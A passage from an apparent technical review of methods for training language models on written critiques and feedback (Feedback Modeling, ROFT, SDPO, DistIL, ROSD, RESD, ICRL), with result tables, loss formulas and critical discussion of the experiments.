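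Song and colleagues instead set the baseline b to the average reward of the eight first attempts. Suppose two of the first attempts are right and all eight second answers are right. The usual baseline gives each second answer an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0. The first-turn baseline gives each an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so training reinforces all eight. The signal disappears only when the first attempts do as well as the second answers. Song and colleagues also considered subtracting each exchange's own first reward, but this is noisier and discards every exchange in which both answers are right.

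The RLTF paper proves that the first-turn baseline adds no bias to the gradient, but the proof assumes probability ratios that the final method leaves out, so the experiments are more useful evidence. On a logic puzzle and on mathematics, the first-turn baseline beat the usual baseline, and both beat copying the correct second answers.

### First attempts after training

A program generated the puzzles. In Knights and Knaves, the solver works out which of five people always lie. In Binary Matrix, it finds the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and in Shortest Path, it finds a route around obstacles. Each puzzle had 19,800 training examples and 200 test examples. For mathematics, Song and colleagues trained on one of two problem collections, DAPO or DeepMath, and tested on AIME24 and the 500 competition problems of MATH500. They also trained on LitBench, a set of story-writing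 tasks, and tested on WritingBench, which covers many other kinds of writing.

The table shows first-attempt scores, in percent for puzzles and mathematics and on a ten-point scale for writing. Feedback Modeling adds a loss on the critic's words to two-turn training, so the two-turn column shows the results without that loss. ReLook had no such comparison run.

| Task | Untrained | Reward, one turn | Reward, two turns | Self Distillation | Feedback Modeling |
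|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
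| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On Knights and Knaves, training with the loss on the critic's words raised first-attempt accuracy from 35.2% to 88.0%. This is strong evidence that learning to predict criticism can improve the answers a model writes without receiving any. On MATH500, the gain was 4.4 points with one training set and 5.8 with the other.

Without either addition, two-turn training mostly left first-attempt accuracy about the same as one-turn training did, but it did teach the solver to use a critic. With the critic present, the solver's score rose from 35.2% to 63.6% on Knights and Knaves and from 52.3% to 69.2% on MATH500 (DAPO). Binary Matrix is a large exception that Song and colleagues don't discuss: two-turn training alone raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%, and the new methods added less than three points.

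On Shortest Path, reward training led the solver to answer "infeasible" for every grid, whether or not a route existed. Its 38.5% may therefore be little more than the share of test grids that have no route. In one training example from RLTF, the solver makes this mistake and the critic replies that a particular move is legal, which helps the solver correct its answer in a way that a zero reward does not. A large part of the gain on this puzzle could come from the solver no longer answering "infeasible" every time.

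Feedback Modeling did better on most of the puzzles and mathematics, while Self Distillation did better on writing. Song and colleagues suggest that a solver's second answers to writing tasks are closer to what it would have written without feedback, so training on them causes less mismatch. They also tried Feedback Descent, which uses written feedback to improve the prompt without changing the weights. It barely changed the puzzle scores but reached 8.25 on LitBench, close to Feedback Modeling's 8.40. Advice about writing a good story seems easier to put in a prompt than skill at solving logic puzzles.

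### How much of the critic's help remains

An appendix gives the scores of second answers, written with the external critic's help, for every task except WritingBench. Retained shares can be calculated from these scores. The internalised scores are for first attempts, with no self-editing. In the last two columns, the first figure uses the untrained solver as the baseline, and the second uses the solver trained on one-turn reward.

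| Task | Untrained, with critic | Self Distillation, with critic | Feedback Modeling, with critic | Share, Self Distillation | Share, Feedback Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 11.9 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 89% / 82% | 96% / 94% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 99% / 98% | 98% / 98% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 89.2 | 97.6 | 93% / 88% | 92% / 88% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 58.3 | 72.5 | 77.1 | 49% / 11% | 48% / 17% |
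| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 58.3 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 57% / 19% | 62% / 33% |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 4.2 | 18.5 | 25.0 | 39% / 24% | 26% / 13% |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 4.2 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 19% / 10% | 18% / 10% |
| LitBench | 5.84 | 9.20 | 8.60 | 92% / 83% | 95% / 89% |

With the reward-trained solver as the baseline, the shares range from 82% to 98% on puzzles and stories but only from 10% to 33% in mathematics. The test puzzles come from the same generator as the training puzzles, so a solver that learns the right procedure no longer needs a critic. Mathematics problems vary more, so training can't fully prepare the solver for a new one, and a critic that can solve it still helps.

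The critic sometimes gives away the answer, too. In one DeepMath example, the solver sets up the problem correctly but adds two numbers wrongly, and the critique states the correct sum, 56,841, which is the answer to the problem. Some of the critic's benefit in mathematics therefore comes from the larger model solving part of the problem, and no amount of reflection training would give an 8-billion-parameter model the ability of one with 235 billion. The critic-loop scores may also be slightly too high, because Song and colleagues end an exchange once the answer is correct unless they state otherwise, so a bad critique can't spoil a right answer.

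The untrained solver's scores with the critic allow a comparison missing from ReLook, between a trained solver and an untrained one that has a critic. On MATH500, the untrained solver reached 58.3% with the critic. Feedback Modeling reached 56.7% without one after training on DAPO, and 63.6% after training on DeepMath. Training could thus roughly match this one round of criticism, or do somewhat better. On the puzzles, training was clearly better. The critic added nothing to the untrained solver's score on Binary Matrix or Shortest Path and about six points on Knights and Knaves, probably because the solver was too weak to use the criticism.

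### Whether the words matter

A second turn might help even if the critique contained nothing useful. To test this, Song and colleagues replaced the critique with one sentence on whether the previous answer was correct. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, Self Distillation did clearly worse with this sentence than with full critiques, on both first and second attempts. Under plain two-turn training, the type of feedback made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves. This fits the earlier result, since first attempts hardly benefit from critiques under such training, however detailed the critiques are.

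The content of the critique therefore matters, at least for Self Distillation. Song and colleagues didn't repeat the test for Feedback Modeling, where the solver would have had only a verdict to predict. They also didn't train a solver directly on Qwen3-235B's solutions, so we can't tell how much of the gain is specific to criticism and how much would have come from any method of learning from a far stronger model. The leaked answers make this a serious gap, particularly for Self Distillation, which rewards the solver for repeating them.

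### Five rounds of self-written feedback

A solver that has learned to predict critiques can also write them. Song and colleagues let the trained solver criticise and revise its own answers for up to five rounds, again on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. For comparison, they trained another solver to criticise itself by reward alone. This solver critiqued its answer, revised the answer, and earned a reward for the critique if the revision was correct.

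On MATH500, rewarding self-critique barely changed how much the solver gained from revising, but adding the loss on the external critic's words clearly increased the gain. This is probably because a weak critic rarely writes a comment that leads to a correct revision, so it has few successes to learn from, while the external critic's text gives it examples of good comments. The solver trained with this loss still levelled off after a few rounds and did not keep improving for longer than the others.

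Feedback Modeling therefore produces both a better first attempt and a usable self-critique loop. ReLook's scores combine the two effects, but Song and colleagues measured them separately. The better first attempt doesn't depend on the self-critique loop.

### Why predicting criticism might improve answers

In their plain-language summary for ICML 2026, Song and colleagues describe Feedback Modeling as sharpening the model's "internal error awareness". In the paper's theory, a language model turns a problem and an answer into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, which it uses both to write answers and to criticise them. To predict the comment "you assumed what you had to prove", the model needs a representation that separates circular arguments from sound ones. That distinction may also influence which arguments it writes.

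Reward alone is a poor way to learn such distinctions when successes are rare, whereas a critique is available for every failure. If a fraction ε of attempts succeed, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single attempt is theoretically at most √ε, and the solver needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to determine whether even one aspect of the representation should move up or down. The untrained solver's success rate was 5.8% on Knights and Knaves and 0.1% on Binary Matrix, so it would need about 17 and 1,000 attempts respectively. Successful attempts may also be too similar to provide any information about large parts of the representation.

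The theory compares how far training moves the representation in the directions that reward barely touches. With reward alone, the distance is at most proportional to ε. With T steps of Feedback Modeling, the expected squared distance is

ρ²λ² ( T · tr(C) + T² ‖m‖² )

Here ρ is the step size, m is the average push from the critic's words in those directions, and C describes how much that push varies between critiques. The average push m is large while the solver's predictions differ systematically from what the critic writes, and it shrinks as the solver learns to predict the critic.

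This result rests on several simplifying assumptions. The solver's attempts always come from its untrained version, so the theory covers only the start of training. The probability of an answer depends on a linear score of the representation. Each critique is one item from a fixed list, not a paragraph of text. Most importantly, the theory assumes that critiques carry information in the neglected directions, which is much of what one would want to establish. Song and colleagues show that predicting criticism changes the solver's representation in directions that reward would leave unchanged. They acknowledge that they don't prove that this improves reward, so experiments have to show that the change helps.

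### Can a model learn from criticism alone?

RLTF always combines criticism with a reward for answers. Three other studies tested training on criticism instead of answers, and their results conflict.

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter solver to write programs. For part of the training data, the model judged somebody else's program instead of writing one. It wrote a critique without any text from an external critic to imitate, ended it with a verdict of true or false, and earned a reward of 1 if the verdict agreed with the program's test results.

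| Share of critique tasks in training | Average over coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 44.8 |
| 0% (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 45.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 |
| 100% | 44.5 |

Training on a mixture with 20% critique tasks helped, but training on critique tasks alone did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning and left the model slightly worse than before training. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the model got used to judging programs and became worse at writing them. The drop was largest on a set of hard problems, where the score fell from 20.9 to 17.6. The differences are small, and the researchers chose their checkpoints using one of the benchmarks in the average. However, the 20% mixture also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on logic problems unrelated to code (52.8 to 48.8) and on coding with an 8-billion-parameter model (51.5 to 49.8).

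Critique-Coder writes no separate critique when it answers, though it reasons at length before giving its program, and this reasoning grew longer after training. Ruan and colleagues also tried adding explicit self-critique. The model wrote ten programs for each problem and 64 critiques of each program, and they picked the program with the most favourable verdicts. This brought no improvement. The solver in RLTF did gain from its own feedback, but it had learned from text written by a much larger critic, and it used the feedback to revise its answers rather than to choose among finished ones.

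Training on critiques alone worked better in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering and often stop to check themselves, though many of these checks achieve nothing. In self-critique fine-tuning (SCFT), the model solves a problem and then critiques its own solution. Critiques that end with the right answer go into the training set, and the model learns to reproduce them with the same kind of cross-entropy loss as in Feedback Modeling. The training set contains no ordinary question-answer pairs.

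Training on critiques with SCFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics and science tests from 58.5% to 61.7%. Training on an equal number of the model's own correct solutions raised it to 59.1%, which is 2.6 points lower. For the three other models, the advantage of critiques over solutions was between 0.8 and 1.2 points. SCFT doesn't quite isolate the effect of criticism, because the critiques contain corrected working and a final answer, so the model still practises solving problems.

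Wang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning with a reflection reward. GPT-4o scores the checks in the model's reasoning from 0 to 10. A check that finds an error where there is none or approves a wrong step gets at most 2. This training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 65.1%. In a separate test on a smaller model, rewarding only correct answers or only good reflection left accuracy on AIME24 at about 42% to 44%, while rewarding both brought it to a peak near 49%. Rewarding good reflection evidently could not replace rewarding correct answers, which agrees with Critique-Coder.

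At inference the model gets only the question, with no request for a critique. It still checks itself in its chain of thought, and the reflection reward encourages it to do this well. Its scores therefore measure a single response that may contain self-criticism, which is something between a pure first attempt and a self-critique loop. Wang and colleagues also report that a larger share of the model's reflections occur in correct answers after training. That share can rise just because the model answers more questions correctly, so it is weak evidence that the reflections improved.

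In a better test, the model corrected another model's AIME24 answers, of which 23.3% were right. Before training, its corrections lowered the score to 20.0%. After SCFT they raised it to 33.3%, and after training with the reflection reward, to 50.0%. Training made it a better critic, but the same model scored 63.1% when it solved the problems itself, so a user with access to it would do better to have it solve them directly.

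### Agents that explain their own attempts

The September 2026 paper on self-retrospection mentioned earlier provides the cleanest test of criticism alone. Its method, retrospection-only fine-tuning (ROFT), trains a software agent, a model that edits code and runs commands over many steps. The agent attempts a task, sees the test results, and then writes four short accounts of what it assumed, what the evidence showed and what it should do next time. Training applies a cross-entropy loss only to these accounts, not to the agent's actions, and uses no reward or larger teacher. The accounts need not contain a working solution. On a new task, the agent writes no account and receives none of the old ones.

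On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, the 4-billion-parameter agent solved 44.2% before training, 49.2% after 20 rounds of ROFT, and 48.0% after 40 rounds of GRPO. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GRPO raised the agent's score from 23.9% to 25.3%. The paper gives ROFT's score there as 26.8% in the abstract and 29.0% in the body. ROFT's lead over GRPO on the first benchmark is six tasks, too few to settle which method is better. Still, explanations alone did about as well as reward, and the gap was larger for a 9-billion-parameter agent, which scored 58.8% with ROFT and 55.8% with GRPO.

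The researchers also adapted several earlier methods to the same agent and benchmark. Self-critique fine-tuning reached 46.8%, and Critique Fine-Tuning, a 2025 method in which the student learns to write a stronger model's critiques, reached 46.0%. The stronger critic did not produce better training text here, possibly because its critiques were unlike anything the student would have written. The score also fell, to 47.4%, when a frozen copy of the untrained agent wrote the accounts. Wang and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where critiques from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 gave the same single-answer accuracy on AIME24 as the model's own, 60.2%. RLTF has no equivalent run with self-written critiques, so it is unclear whether it needed its large critic.

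Removing the final verdict from the material the agent reads before writing its accounts left the score unchanged at 49.2%. The agent usually runs its own tests along the way, so it often has good evidence about what went wrong. Together with RLTF's test with a one-sentence verdict, this suggests that most of what a model learns from criticism comes from the explanation of the error.

ROFT also bears on the claim that a model can learn from criticism where it can't learn from reward. The researchers picked individual tasks that the untrained agent had failed in all 64 attempts, so GRPO would normally have had no successes to learn from. After 40 rounds of training on its own explanations of its failures, the agent solved one of these tasks in 1.75% of attempts and another in 3.29%. The researchers also measured how training changed the probability of steps in old attempts. ROFT made 32% of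 correct steps and 21% of incorrect steps more likely, whereas GRPO did so for both at about the same rate, 44% and 45%. GPT-6 Astra labeled the steps as correct or incorrect, and no human checked its labels. If they are sound, training on explanations changes how the agent acts and favors correct steps.

It is unclear why critique-only training helped this agent and hurt Critique-Coder. One difference is that the agent explained its own attempts, while Critique-Coder judged programs from another model. Another is that ROFT trains on every word of an explanation, while Critique-Coder is rewarded only for a correct final verdict, which a model can reach for the wrong reasons. No experiment has varied these two factors separately on the same task.

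## Self-distillation: training a model to act as if it had read the feedback

Self-distillation trains a model to answer as it would have with a critique in its prompt. Feedback Modeling and ROFT instead train a model to write about mistakes, and its answers improve as a by-product. Because self-distillation doesn't teach the model to write critiques, any benefit has to show up in its first attempts. Dong's web-page method works this way, and RLTF's Self Distillation, which trains on corrected answers, is loosely related.

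The best-known version is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues, a group mostly at ETH Zurich, released in January 2026.

### One wrong line of code

In SDPO, the solver answers a request and gets feedback, such as an error message from a test program. The same model then processes its answer a second time with the feedback in its prompt. It generates no new text in this pass. It only recalculates how probable each token of the old answer would have been with the feedback there from the start. The model in this role is the self-teacher, and training moves the model without feedback, the student, towards it:

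L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y<t) ‖ sg[ π(· | x, f, y<t) ] )

Here x is the request, f the feedback, and y<t the part of the answer before token t. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise training could also lower the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B writes `return list(range(1, n + 1))` when asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` already stops before its second number, so the fix is to delete `+ 1`. With the feedback in the prompt, the probability drops mainly at the mistake and stays about the same for most of the line.

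Suppose after `range(1, n` the student gives `+ 1` a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, while the self-teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence here is about 1.15, and it is close to zero wherever the two agree. The gradient has the same form as GRPO's, but every candidate token gets its own advantage, log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability), which is −1.50 for `+ 1` and +2.08 for the bracket. Training therefore makes the bracket more probable even though the student never generated it.

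The words "Don't include n" are never a target in the loss, so the model learns to leave out n without learning to produce those words. This is also a limitation, because the request doesn't indicate that n is unwanted, and a model that learns this correction will leave n out even for users who want it.

### Results on science questions and code

Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO without written feedback, on undergraduate science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. If one of the solver's attempts at a question succeeded, it served as the feedback for the failed ones. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% over five tasks and two models, compared with about 67% for GRPO. The gap was largest in chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. In biology, SDPO scored about three points lower than GRPO with both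 models.

The test with real feedback used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, and the model received error messages and failed test cases. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. Ordinary fine-tuning on the self-teacher's successful answers reached only 42.7%, so much of the benefit seems to come from correcting the student's own text.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

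### The teacher's score and the student's

A self-teacher can also write answers, and its score shows how much the feedback helps while it is still in the prompt. Hübotter and colleagues measured this score on LiveCodeBench for four kinds of feedback, then trained a student with each kind.

| In the self-teacher's prompt | Untrained model with feedback | Trained model without feedback |
|---|---|---|
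| Test output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| One of the model's own correct solutions, if any | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

In every row, the trained student does at least as well without feedback as the untrained model did with it. When the feedback includes test output and a correct solution, the student's gain over the untrained model's 27.9% is about 140% of the gain the untrained model got from seeing the feedback.

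This doesn't mean that training a model on feedback works better than letting it read the feedback. The untrained model got one round of feedback, while the student had up to 60 training steps on the same 131 problems used to score it. Half of the tests used for scoring had also produced the feedback. The self-teacher also improves during training, so a share measured against its later score would be lower.

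Still, the student surpassed the initial self-teacher even when that teacher was frozen at its starting weights. The student's best score was then 48.8%, close to the 49.3% it reached with a slowly updated teacher. It could surpass the frozen teacher probably because its weights accumulate corrections from many attempts, while each piece of feedback corrects only one.

Hübotter and colleagues also compared feedback in the prompt with feedback in the weights more directly, using nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves and allowing 2,750 attempts at each. Keeping feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt led to a solution in 35.6% of runs, compared with 41.5% when the model tried again without feedback. Updating the weights with SDPO after each batch of attempts led to a solution in 53.2%. The prompt filled up after roughly a thousand attempts and the oldest feedback was dropped,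 which may explain part of the difference. The model was trained on a single test problem while still receiving feedback on it, so the experiment doesn't measure performance on new problems. It shows that a model can benefit more from feedback through its weights than through its prompt, at least when there is a lot of feedback.

### When a better teacher makes the student worse

In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) proved that a student can fail to improve when it moves towards a better teacher under the divergences that SDPO uses. Their counterexample is a single choice among three options. The table gives the probabilities before training and after one small step with each of two losses.

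| Option | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a reverse-KL step | Student after a cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.552 | 0.515 |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The teacher is better on average because it picks the good option more often, but it also picks the bad one more often and almost never the mediocre one. Reverse KL is the divergence with the student first, as in SDPO's loss. Writing p for the student's probability of an option and q for the teacher's, a step of size η changes p to

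p − η p ( log(p/q) − KL(p‖q) )

The logarithm is −1.79 for the good option, +2.20 for the mediocre one and −0.26 for the bad one. Its average under the student's probabilities, which is the KL term, is 0.77. The good and bad options both gain probability because their logarithms are below this average, but the factor p scales each gain by the option's current probability. The bad option starts with ten times the probability of the good one, and it gains about four fifths of what the mediocre option loses. With η = 0.1, the expected reward falls from 0.275 to 0.256.

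If the same calculation uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Hübotter and colleagues prefer in practice, the reward still falls, but by less than a tenth as much.

Agrawal and colleagues propose a method called DistIL, which uses cross-entropy with the teacher's distribution as the target. Its step is simply

p + η (q − p)

Every probability moves a tenth of the way towards the teacher's, so the expected reward also moves a tenth of the way towards the teacher's. The bad option still gains, because the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, but the good one gains more. The paper attributes the failure to "f-divergences", but that family includes KL with the teacher first, which has the same gradient as cross-entropy and therefore the same guarantee. Only some f-divergences have this problem.

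DistIL is on-policy, so it applies this loss to the student's own text, including the text that follows the student's mistakes. The idea comes from DAgger, an older algorithm in which a learner acts and an expert labels the situations the learner reaches.

The guarantee assumes that the teacher earns a higher average reward than the student and that the step is small, with its size measured by how far it changes probabilities rather than weights (a "natural gradient" step). It also assumes that the student's weights can move its probabilities straight towards the teacher's. The proof treats the distribution of texts that the student generates as fixed, although every real update changes it. A second theorem drops this last assumption, but it requires that the teacher never give a token vastly more probability than the student does, and it only limits how far the student's average reward ends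 up below the teacher's.

Another weakness of SDPO is that it compares student and teacher one token at a time. If the student picks an awkward data structure in line 2 of a program and runs into trouble in line 20, the disagreement appears in line 20 and only line 20 gets corrected. DistIL adds a term that makes early tokens less probable if they lead to more disagreement later. Later disagreement suggests that an early choice was bad but doesn't prove it, so this term can either help or hurt. In a two-step example from Agrawal and colleagues, it raises the reward from 1/3 to 2/5 because the rewarded option avoids the disagreement. If the reward were instead on the option that leads to disagreement, the same adjustment would lower the reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

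In practice, DistIL's advantage is modest. On LiveCodeBench it reached 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. On the science questions it averaged about three points more than SDPO with both Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct. On materials science, cross-entropy without the term for later disagreement did worse than the full method, so the choice of divergence alone doesn't explain the gain.

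### Feedback that follows the solver's own steps

The table of SDPO's feedback types showed that adding the failed attempt to the prompt hurts. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) of Gensyn looked more closely at what the feedback should contain. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems. The self-teacher's prompt held a reference solution in one condition and a step-by-step critique in another. A frozen 32-billion-parameter critic wrote the critique by copying the solver's correct steps word for word and rewriting the rest in the solver's style.

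| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority answer (12 tries) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-aligned critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The test set had only 30 problems, so the 13-point gap in majority answers is four problems. Kara and Ersoy also used those same problems to pick the best checkpoint for each measure, which inflates every score.

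Kara and Ersoy's analysis of individual tokens is more informative. With a reference solution in the prompt, nearly every token of a fully correct answer became less probable, because the reference used different notation and took a different route. Training would have pushed the solver away from correct reasoning because of what they call "stylistic disagreement". The web version, Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, goes further, describing a recurring failure in which the model copies the style of the assisted answer and not its reasoning. The token measurements support that explanation, but they come from a few sample problems, and nobody measured the style of the trained solver's answers.

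The wording of the critique could push a step's probability in the wrong direction. When the critic wrote only that a step was correct, without repeating it, the step's tokens became less probable. When it quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the wrong step became more probable. Kara and Ersoy suspect this happens because language models tend to continue sequences already in the prompt. Their critic therefore copies the solution up to the error, leaves the error out and continues correctly.

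However, the critic had the reference solution too, and its critique of a wrong attempt included a complete corrected solution. The comparison therefore favours an answer rewritten to follow the solver's own approach, and doesn't test criticism against answers.

### Training only from the first wrong sentence

Another way to protect correct reasoning is to leave it out of the loss. In *Beyond Imitation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly SDPO pushes a model to change different parts of its wrong answers to science questions. On all three benchmarks they checked, the average divergence per token was larger in the valid reasoning before the first error than in the sentence containing the error.

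Their method, ROSD, has the model compare each failed attempt with the shortest successful one in its group. The model writes a short idea for fixing the failure, e, and quotes the first wrong sentence. The self-teacher gets the idea and not the full solution, and the loss starts at the quoted sentence:

L = Σₜ mₜ JSD( π(· | x, y<t) ‖ sg[ π(· | x, e, y<t) ] )

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and mₜ is 0 before the first wrong sentence and 1 from there on. If the program can't find the quoted sentence in the answer, training uses the whole text.

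Averaged over four sciences and tool use, Qwen3-4B scored 67.0% with SDPO, 69.9% with GRPO and 72.8% with ROSD. For Qwen3-8B, the three methods scored within 1.5 points of each other. Zhao and colleagues trained for longer than Hübotter and colleagues had, and on Qwen3-4B SDPO's accuracy eventually collapsed in both domains whose training curves they examined, while ROSD's did not.

The short written idea contributed more than the masking. With Qwen3-4B, replacing the idea with the full solution lowered the average to 67.6%, and applying the loss to the whole answer lowered it to 69.7%. ROSD can't learn from problems the solver always fails, because it needs at least one success in each group.

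### Reflections on failures without a solution

Many of SDPO's results depend on the solver's own correct solutions. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed one attempt at a time, so there was no successful attempt from the same group to use, and SDPO learned little from raw error messages. An error message shows that a program failed, but often not which decision caused the failure.

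In the RESD method, the model first writes a reflection on what went wrong. It also keeps a "playbook" of lessons from earlier failures and removes entries that turn out to be misleading. A buffer stores any solutions the model has found. All of this goes into the self-teacher's prompt, and the student trains to solve tasks without it.

One task was to write small programs, in an unfamiliar language, that check a tape of coloured symbols for a pattern. Qwen3-4B solved 0.4% of the test problems before training, 1.0% after SDPO and 35.8% after RESD. In one case the model's first program referred to a state that didn't exist. The second rejected any tape that began with a symbol outside the pattern. The third fixed this but could loop forever on an empty tape, and the fourth was correct. The reflections turned each failure into a rule about when to skip a symbol and when to reject the tape.

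Removing the reflections lowered the average share of test cases passed on this task from 77.0% to 51.4%, and removing the playbook lowered it to 60.7%. The effect was much smaller on a financial labelling task, where the untrained model already solved 39%. SDPO reached 50% there when it also trained on successes, and RESD reached 54%. Zhang and colleagues found that RESD became unstable later in training, and they suggest switching to GRPO once successes are common.

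*Counterfactual Distillation*, by Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea to agents that act over many steps. The agent reflects on its attempt, names the step where it went wrong and writes a short lesson. The program then restores the environment to that step, and the agent chooses again with the lesson in its prompt. Training uses the new action a′ without the lesson:

L = −log π( a′ | h, q )

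where h is the history up to that step and q the instruction. A second loss on successful attempts protects existing skills. Unlike SDPO, this trains on text that the model wrote with extra help, which is the off-policy arrangement that did worse in Hübotter and colleagues' coding test. It nevertheless raised the chance of at least one success in 128 tries by up to 14 points over the untrained model. When Ge and colleagues alternated it with GRPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, single-try success was eight points higher than with GRPO alone.

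### Suppressed doubt

In the science and tool-use tests, SDPO's answers are on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues consider this a gain in efficiency. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times, remarked that it was going in circles and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly with a response one-seventh as long.

Kim, Luo and colleagues reported in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026) that the same shortening can seriously harm performance in mathematics. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 100 problems with different amounts of help, and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

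| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final solution without the reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that has the solution in its prompt has little need to express uncertainty, and a student trained to imitate it learns to write just as confidently without the solution. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view, its score on AIME24 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. It fell only to 51.0% when the 800 correct answers were written without help.

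SDPO itself caused a smaller but still large drop. With full solutions in the self-teacher's prompt, the model's AIME24 score fell by about 40%, even though the teacher was right 98% of the time on its problems. GRPO raised the score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning from the solutions reduced SDPO's drop but didn't eliminate it.

Fewer doubt words could be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause. To test this, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during ordinary GRPO, with no teacher involved. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that losing expressions of doubt causes some of the harm. An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), found something similar by fine-tuning four models on their own reasoning with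 the doubt suppressed. All four got worse on AIME24, and the same DeepSeek model fell from 50% to 30%.

Kim and colleagues attribute SDPO's earlier successes to the narrow range of tasks. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, and the LiveCodeBench test reuses its training problems. When they varied the number of mathematics problems in training, SDPO learned sets of up to 128 quickly and with much shorter answers, but fell behind GRPO on a set of 512. It did worst on unseen problems after training on the smallest sets. A model can apparently do without "wait" on kinds of problems it has seen many times, but still needs it on new kinds.

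Later results from Agrawal and colleagues complicate this account. They trained on 738 very hard mathematics problems, with reference solutions in the teacher's prompt, and tested on other competitions. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME25 rose from 66.9% to 68.3% with SDPO and to 71.1% with DistIL. With a 4-billion-parameter model, SDPO lost just under a point and DistIL gained five. If a small training set were enough to cause the harm, all four students should have got worse, but only one of the four did. However, Agrawal and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps, which could hide a later decline, and their reference solutions may differ in style from the model-written ones that Kim and colleagues used.

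## ICRL: one model trained as both solver and critic

In most of the methods described so far, training improves only the solver, and the feedback comes from a fixed source such as a larger model or a test program. ICRL, which Lin and colleagues released in May 2026, also trains the critic, using one set of weights for both roles. One prompt tells the model to do a task, and another tells it to explain why an attempt failed. Lin and colleagues scored the trained solver alone, with its own criticism, and with criticism from larger models.

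### How the critic earns its reward

One of the test environments is ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household where the solver types commands to move around and handle objects. In one example, the task is to cool an apple and put it in the microwave. The solver takes the apple to the sink, can't cool it there, and keeps going back and forth between the sink and the fridge. The critic receives the whole attempt and its reward, then writes three tips. The most useful tip is to cool things in the fridge. The solver then starts again with the task and the tips in its prompt, but without its old attempt.

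If the retry succeeds, the critic earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns the change in the solver's reward:

r(critique) = r(retry) − r(failed attempt)

This difference matters only where the environment gives partial credit. WebShop, a simulated online store, scores a purchase by how many of the shopper's requirements it meets. ALFWorld gives no partial credit, so the critic gets no reward whenever a retry fails.

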